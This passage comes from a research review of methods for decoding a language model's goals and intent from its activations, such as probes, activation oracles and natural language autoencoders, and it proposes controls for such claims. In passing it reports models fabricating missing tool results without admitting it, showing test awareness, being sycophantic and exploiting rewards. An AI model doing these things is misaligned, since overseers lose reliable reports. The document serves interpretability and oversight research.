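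The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, so its actions broadly agreed with its decoded beliefs. Averaging their results for the real grids in the same way gives about 87%, so the decoded maps predicted the model's moves slightly less well. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, agreement rose above the figure for the real grids, though some of that rise is automatic because extra positions let more moves count as optimal.

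Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. It got the next move right 66.49% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences, which counted as correct only if every move was right. Activations from after the reasoning gave more accurate predictions for up to four moves, and the earlier activations did better beyond that. Still, from the earlier activations, the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the overall route to representing the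 immediate step. A predictor given only the grid would be a fairer baseline than random guessing, since sensible routes avoid walls and often continue in the same direction.

It is also unclear whether the model used the information the decoders read. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens the decoders read had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move.

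A high score can also obscure a competing influence. In the grids with a useless key, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key, but 97.2% of all its moves were optimal. The detours were therefore only about 2% of all moves, and a score for reaching the goal square would be close to perfect. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Both routes count as optimal, so the researchers would detect any pull towards the key only if they also scored "collect the key".

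These scores couldn't be used to train a useful decoder of goals because the stated goal was the same in every run. The decoder could be correct in every run by always returning "reach the goal square".

### Predicting preferences from one activation

Gilg and colleagues used behavioural labels that differ from prompt to prompt. They repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. From its choices among 6,000 tasks, including maths, fiction and harmful requests, they fitted a utility $\mu_i$ for each task, so that tasks with higher utilities tend to win. They then trained a linear probe,

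$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b,$$

to predict the utility from a single activation $x$, recorded at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The label thus summarises many choices, but the probe sees only one moment.

The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B on tasks left out of training. When whole topics were left out, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on vectors from a separate model that only encodes the content of a text. This probe did worse, especially on new topics, so the subject of a task probably doesn't explain the whole result.

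A stricter test gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed only the last sentence, for instance from a fascination with TED talks on AI to finding them dull. Comparing the probe's scores under the two versions ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The probe therefore tracked something that changes while the task stays the same, although the prompt in this test states the preference.

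Personas were a harder test. When Gemma played the assistant, the probe's scores were on average 4.52 points higher for harmless answers than for harmful ones. When it played an evil character, harmful answers scored 1.15 points higher, while the probe on text content still gave harmless answers the higher scores. On Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. The probe trained on Gemma's assistant also predicted the evil character's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24. That is better than the −0.15 from assuming the character shares the assistant's preferences, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The probes showed essentially no transfer between Qwen's assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist.

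Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. The model chose the steered task between 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. Random directions had no effect. The same methods didn't have a comparably large effect in Qwen, so the evidence that this direction drives choices comes from one model.

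A fitted utility ranks tasks but doesn't explain the ranking, so it isn't a goal-directedness score. Two tasks could have the same utility, one because it is easy and the other because it helps someone. But the experiment shows that a probe can learn to predict, from a single activation, a quantity computed from many choices, and that the result can carry over to new topics.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar result for three components of reward-seeking. Its probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 85 to 90% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance. The signals appeared before the model began to exploit its reward openly. However, the labels came from responses the researchers had elicited from the model, not from a score of its behaviour.

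### What free-text decoders have trained on

All these decoders return a number, a map or a list of moves. Nobody appears to have trained a free-text decoder on goal-directedness scores.

The most similar methods train decoders on text. LatentQA's training questions can concern a model's goals or persona, but Barez and colleagues explain that another language model writes the prompts meant to induce these, as well as the questions and answers. The answers therefore describe what a prompt asked for. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that compresses each activation into a small set of concepts and then trains a language model to predict the following text from them. Neither method rewards a decoder for naming the goal that best predicts the model's behavior, nor does the training of activation oracles or NLAs.

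### A worked example

The following illustration shows how scores could be used to grade a decoder. All the numbers are invented.

A model helps people choose between two flights. Researchers have fine-tuned four versions of it on different examples and want to know which goal each one learned to pursue. The candidate goals are to recommend the cheaper flight, the one that arrives earlier, or the one whose airline pays the booking site a commission.

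They first have each version choose between 1,000 pairs of flights. Price, arrival time and commission each favour one flight in every pair, independently of one another, and the order of the flights is random. If a version picks the flight that a goal favours with frequency $p$, its MEG for that goal is

$$\log 2 + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

| Version | Cheapest | Earliest | Commission | Label |
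|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (0.37) | 60% (0.02) | 50% (0) | Cheapest |
| B | 60% (0.02) | 50% (0) | 80% (0.19) | Commission |
| C | 50% (0) | 90% (0.37) | 50% (0) | Earliest |
| D | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | None of these |

The percentages show how often each version chose the flight that best fit the goal, with the MEG in brackets. Version D always picks the first flight in the list, so none of the goals predicts its choices. The labels depend only on what the versions did. If B's training examples were meant to teach it to prefer early arrivals, a label based on that aim would be wrong, and using the score would correct it.

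The researchers then write 50 new prompts for the decoder. In each, one flight is the cheapest, arrives earliest, pays the commission and comes first in the list. All four versions should usually choose that flight, so neither the prompt nor the upcoming choice reveals which version is running. The researchers save the activation at the end of each prompt. A decoder built from the original model describes each activation without access to the scores or the version's name.

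A separate grader reads only the descriptions and matches each one to a goal or to "none of these". For each version, the lower-scoring goals serve as distractors.

| Version | Matched to cheapest | Matched to earliest | Matched to commission | Matched to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **34** | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 24 | 3 | **11** | 12 |
| C | 9 | **31** | 1 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 3 | 1 | **26** |

The correct matches, in bold, add up to 102 out of 200, or 51%. A decoder whose descriptions didn't depend on the version would average 25%, even if it mentioned cheap flights every time.

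The result for version B is worse than the total suggests. The decoder described B as looking for cheap flights more than twice as often as it mentioned the commission, perhaps because a low price is a more common reason to choose a flight. But it mentioned the commission in 11 of 50 descriptions of B and only 4 of 150 descriptions of the other versions, so an investigator should take a mention of the commission seriously and give little weight to its absence.

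An activation oracle could choose from the list of goals directly, without a grader. Denamganaï describes a decoder called StateWitness that scores questions about deception by the margin between two fixed answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* uses a similar method to measure confidence. It computes the probability an oracle gives to each of five labels on a fixed scale. For every oracle tested, the most probable label was "very high" on nearly every sample. If an oracle for the flight model favoured "cheapest" in the same way, the researchers would have to check whether it gave that answer a higher probability for version A than for the other versions. Listing the goals would also make the question a leading one.

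The same labels could train a decoder, but that would take many fine-tuned versions of the model for each goal, with some kept back for testing. With only one version per goal, the decoder could learn to recognise an accidental trace of that version's fine-tuning, as may have happened with the classifier that Xu and Rivera trained on Llama. The researchers would also have to write the training sentences, such as "prefers the cheaper flight". If the trained decoder then wrote that the model was "secretly hunting for bargains", the score would support the preference for cheap flights but not the secrecy.

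### How the labels can go wrong

If a user had asked for the cheapest flight, a decoder could return the right label by recovering the request. Giving every version the same prompts, with no stated goal, prevents this. A decoder may also answer from information in its own weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalizers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they describe, which would make sense if they were using information from their own weights. A decoder made from version A might therefore mention cheap flights whatever activation it received. Using one decoder for all four versions makes this less likely. The researchers can also replace an activation from A with one from C and check that the decoder's answer changes from "cheapest" to "earliest".

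Weak ability can look like the lack of a goal. Imagine another version that tries to find the cheapest flight but is bad at converting currencies. It succeeds 65% of the time, which gives a MEG of only 0.05. To check its ability, the researchers could ask it simply which of two prices is lower. If it gets 70% of these right, the capability-conditioned score from Everitt and colleagues is

$$\frac{65-50}{70-50} = 0.75,$$

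so the version is using most of the ability it has. This control assumes that a model makes a fuller effort on the small task than on the larger one. A model that was careless about both would look more goal-directed than it is. The grid-world study suggests a second control, which is to decode what the model believes about the prices and judge its choices against those beliefs. It only helps if the decoded beliefs are accurate.

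Unsigned scores don't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A version that chose the commission-paying airline only 20% of the time would have the same MEG as version B and could get the same label. The signed variant of MEG prevents this, but the grader's list also needs an entry for avoiding the commission. Otherwise, a correct description of that version would match nothing on the list.

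The test becomes circular if the same choices supply both the labels and the activations. A decoder might predict that the model will pick the 89-euro flight, and a grader who could see the prices would infer that the goal was to save money. The decoder would then have predicted the output without identifying a goal. In the worked example, the grader doesn't see the prices, and the test prompts make one flight the best choice under every goal. Gilg and colleagues similarly fitted their probe to one run of choices and evaluated it on a separate run with different tasks. Researchers could also check whether the decoded goal predicts hotel choices, which weren't used in the scoring.

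Some goals will tie. For example, if the budget airline is always the cheapest, "choose the cheapest flight" and "choose the budget airline" receive identical scores. Adding pairs in which another airline is cheaper would separate them. Small differences in score can also be due to chance. With 1,000 choices, a frequency near 70% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points, so goals at 70% and 72% should count as tied. Researchers can merge goals that remain tied and accept a description of either.

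Even when the label is sound, a decoder can fail to name the goal for more than one reason. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva studied often failed to name a secret word that a linear probe could find in their own activations. For the flight model, researchers could train a probe to detect a preference for commission and test it on versions not used in training. If the probe succeeds and the decoder fails, the activations contain the information but the decoder doesn't report it. If both fail, the preference may be stored at another layer or token, or the model may favour the airline without representing the commission at all.

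## Whether a description adds anything to the transcript

Even when a decoder's description names the right goal, it may contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the transcript. For example, most readers of the macro session would suspect a trick from the transcript alone.

### Text inversion

A verbalizer can produce the same guess in two steps. It reconstructs some of the text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and then infers the purpose from that text, as any reader would. Readers can't tell from the description alone whether this happened. Training encourages this process, because activation oracles are trained to predict nearby tokens and NLAs start by imitating summaries of the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the two steps explicitly, with one model reconstructing the source text from activations and another answering questions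 using only the reconstruction.

A model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so they can't contain information from anywhere else. A description can therefore add to the transcript only by revealing something stored in the weights, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning, or by reporting something the model worked out from the text that a reader would struggle to work out.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's activations add information that the transcript lacks. They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by prompting the model. Their first test used six kinds of factual question from earlier work on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. The target model read a text that mentioned the country,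 and a verbalizer answered the question from the target model's activations. One verbalizer was trained with LatentQA. The other method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations, as that model reads a prompt. The baseline was the same language model answering from the text alone.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verbalizer and the text-only baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the trained verbalizer averaged 61%, the baseline 68% and Patchscopes 27%. If the verbalizers were using privileged information that helped with these questions, they should have beaten the baseline.

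Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from one layer's activations. An ordinary Llama that read only the reconstructions also averaged 64%. A high score on these questions therefore can't rule out that the verbalizer works by inversion, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

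A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge. To test for this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. Neither method got a single attribute right when the verbalizer hadn't learned the biographies. They then tested a verbalizer that had learned the biographies on a target model that hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50% across attributes and methods. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been guesses, but the invented words could only have come from the verbalizer. Verbalizers don't always fail to read unfamiliar biographies, since the activation oracles described earlier named about 14% of such details.

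People who use activation oracles also complain that the answers are vague or invented. An answer such as "the model is working through a calculation" fits almost any maths problem, so nobody can show that it's wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) add that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They made four changes to the training, including using text the target model had written and activations from more layers. The new oracles were much easier to work with but only marginally more capable.

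One direct test for text inversion keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. Users of an oracle for Qwen3-32B wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral passages, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the solutions to both problems in a pair. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems about whether information was missing. However, the model itself may not have detected that a fact was missing, in which case the oracle had nothing to report.

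Some apparent failures come from the scoring. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was no better than chance because it almost always answered "no". But its AUROC was 0.83, meaning that it gave "yes" a higher probability on a randomly chosen sycophantic case than on a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What descriptions have added

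The clearest evidence that descriptions do more than reconstruct the text comes from running differently fine-tuned models on the same prompts. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever writing the word. They then ran the released NLAs, which had been trained only on the original models, over prompts that contained none of the three words. On identical text, the descriptions named the version's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's word at 2.8% at most. Neither the text nor the NLA's own knowledge could produce that difference, because both were the same for all three versions.

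This shows that descriptions can reveal something stored in the weights. It's less informative about an ordinary model's motives, since planted secrets may be unusually easy to find.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but doesn't report well. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, book excerpts from 1700 to 1920, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages. They asked it, in 32 wordings, for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. Qwen answered either from the document or from NLA descriptions of activations at a few random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, although the researchers had removed documents that gave the answer away.

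So the descriptions helped Qwen. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen didn't use well when asked. Whether a description adds anything therefore depends on which model is reading the transcript. An auditor with a stronger model than the one under investigation may gain little, but someone auditing the strongest model available might gain more, because there is no better model to read the transcript.

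Another of their tests is closer to deceptive intent. In 62 clerical tasks, a broken tool made it impossible to find a fact, a citation or a status. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing item and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of activations at the invented item contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge model flagged only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without a fabrication, so the phrases weren't a habit of the decoder. Averaging activations over several tokens raised the detection rate until the window extended past the invented text. Results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs. More importantly, a reader of the whole transcript could notice that the tool had failed and that Qwen reported a result anyway. Without such a reader's score for comparison, the test can't show that the activations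 added anything.

The same baseline would help interpret a result from model audits. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicate test awareness for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in. The model rarely mentioned being tested in its own text. But a reader could often tell a benchmark problem from a real conversation from the text alone, so the gap may partly reflect what benchmark problems look like.

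### Unspoken mathematical reasoning

A transcript is least informative when the model doesn't write down its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer maths problems immediately with a number, and checked whether the NLA description just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique. This became more common early in the NLA's training and then less common, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that describing the technique may help rebuild the activation less than other details do.

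They modelled this test on one by Hu and Greenblatt, which used about 900 competition problems and graded the descriptions in more detail. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. When Gemma was right, the description mentioned its answer 84% of the time, but made clear which number was the answer only 42% of the time. The description contained something like a coherent line of reasoning in 16% of these cases, compared with 1 of the 78 cases where Gemma was wrong.

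Even the coherent descriptions might have been guesses based on the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions after reading only the problem. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation about as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real description, but usually not from a single imitation. In one of the best examples, the description seemed to explain Gemma's answer of 561 as the result of a search for a Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number. Claude Opus, given the problem and the wrong answer, suggested the same mistake.

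These results don't show whether the open models do much hidden reasoning on such problems. If a model mostly guesses, there is no chain of reasoning for an accurate decoder to describe.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a method called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test whether decoders help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

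CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and samples 30 new responses to each version. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs, and a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

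Each experiment can become a claim that a certain edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and leave out anything in between. With 30 responses, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so with a narrower gap, more of the labels would be due to chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each names a cause that the investigating model chose to test. Further filters removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't replicate, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

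A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Except in the transcript-only condition, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which returned short labels for an activation's most active features. The predictor couldn't steer the model or edit the prompt, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table shows the AUROC for claims about Gemma.

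| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the sparse autoencoder clearly worsened Gemini's. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls or more token positions didn't help, and neither did giving the predictor the NLA description of every token in short transcripts.

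The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the NLA text that the predictor read stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Reading every token's description would have raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they helped somewhat to distinguish the two. But adding them to the transcript-only forecast raised its AUROC by only 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the clues mostly repeated patterns already visible in the transcript.

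The NLA's descriptions made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions improved some individual predictions. In one case, Gemma had misread a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding decompiler output. The descriptions repeated the optimisation idea at every token and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor raised its probability that Gemma would repeat the mistake from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat it.

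In another case, the descriptions suggested a plausible motive that was wrong. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The descriptions referred to generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor judged that changing an unrelated tool's default setting was unlikely to matter. But that setting was "xqc", and Gemma had copied it. When the researchers changed the setting, Gemma stopped using the name. "Trick to obscure intent" could likewise attribute a plausible motive to a line that the model produced for a more mundane reason.

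Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to come up with explanations. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the language switching, the misreported calculator result and the rhyming couplet, and asked older Claude models for possible causes. For each behaviour, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

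These results seem to conflict with decoders' success on planted goals. The difference may be that a planted goal often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary model, the cause of its behavior is usually part of the prompt, and the difficulty is finding which part matters.

CHIVE covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can change, and a researcher could test the causes of such behaviour by running the edit, without a decoder. Decoders matter most where no such experiment exists, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. In CHIVE, decoders found few causes even though the causes were simple enough to verify. This is a bad sign for the harder cases, although decoders could conceivably do better there.

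### Whether pressure changed the answer

Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result with a narrower question. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then another question with the square beside a wrong option. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, so the square had misled it. At other times it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. A judge had to distinguish these two cases using the NLA's description at the last square, with 48 labelled descriptions as a guide.

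The judge's score stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training. Nor did it rise with changes that helped on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing gave the NLA activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a weighted summary of earlier positions. They also added a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Factual accuracy rose substantially. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is a reason for care in rewarding a decoder for avoiding errors. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

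There is some evidence that activations contain information missing from the descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood gave two open models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood then used simple classifiers to predict three facts from the words in the NLA descriptions. In one set of results, the AUROC was 0.992 for the model's answer and 0.814 for the direction of the pressure, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. A probe trained on the same activations did better than the descriptions on the last question, by 0.06 to 0.28. However, the probe might have picked up how easily the model's answer changes on a given kind of question, rather than the effect of the pressure in that case.

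Sood also added a sentence to each description saying whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation no better when the sentence was true than when it was false. If this holds generally, reconstruction training doesn't reward an NLA for reporting such facts, even when the activations contain them. One dataset was an exception, with scores of 0.83 to 0.92 for whether the answer had changed, but it had only 32 distinct claims and much repeated wording.

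Interventions can answer this kind of question more directly. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The second model explicitly acknowledged the suggestion in only a handful of 500 responses. The researchers then replaced activations from one condition with those from the other. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the tokens of the final question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation, where someone reading the model's stated reasons would not have found it.

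### Which question a claim of intent asks

Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate what the activations represent, what the model computed, and what would change its behaviour.

| Question | For the macro flag | What descriptions have added to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What do the activations represent? | Do they contain information about a grader? | Secrets stored in the weights, and facts that a weaker reader misses |
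| What did the model compute? | Did it work out what the grader would check before writing the flag? | Occasional answers or methods, mixed with inventions and hard to tell from guesses |
| What would change the behaviour? | Would the flag disappear if nothing checked the script? | No measurable gain in CHIVE |

Claims about anticipated output depend only on what the activations represent. Claims about a current plan also depend on what the model computed and what would change its behaviour. Claims about goals and persona dispositions depend mainly on what would change its behaviour. The description "Trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" is mainly a claim about a goal, so it depends mainly on what would change the model's behaviour, and this is the kind of question where decoders have so far added least to the transcript.

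### Minimum controls

An experiment that claims to decode intent should include at least these controls, whatever the source of its labels.

1. **A strong reader with the transcript alone.** This reader should get the same questions, labelled examples and number of attempts as the reader with the descriptions. For the macro flag, the decoder has to beat a capable model that can see the ban, the macros and the flag.

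2. **A description from a similar text with a different answer.** Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measure how much more probable the right answer becomes when the reader gets the matching description. This matters because a description can be useful and still mostly wrong: in the released NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of assertions. For the flag, the comparison could be a nearly identical script in a session that allowed macros.

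3. **The same text in a different model.** If two models have different goals but read the same words, the description should change with the model. Text inversion would give the same description for both.

4. **A verbalizer that doesn't know the answer.** Researchers should build it from a copy of the model that hasn't learned the goal. They should also run it with no activation and with activations from unrelated text, to see how often it mentions deception anyway.

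5. **Questions, layers and positions fixed in advance.** Anyone who reads thousands of descriptions will find a few that suggest a motive. A fixed rule needn't miss much. On three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues explained only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation's structure, and kept about 96% of the success rate from explaining all of them.

6. **A test of the judge.** Sood planted a word in every description from a case where pressure had worked and in none of the others. The judge model failed to notice it. A judge that misses so plain a signal can't show that descriptions lack information about intent, and researchers should also check how often it finds intent in shuffled descriptions.

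7. **An intervention whose result the description predicts.** Researchers should write down the prediction first, include plausible edits that should have no effect, and repeat each condition enough times to measure a rate. For the flag, the irrelevant edit should be about as noticeable as the message that nothing will check the script.
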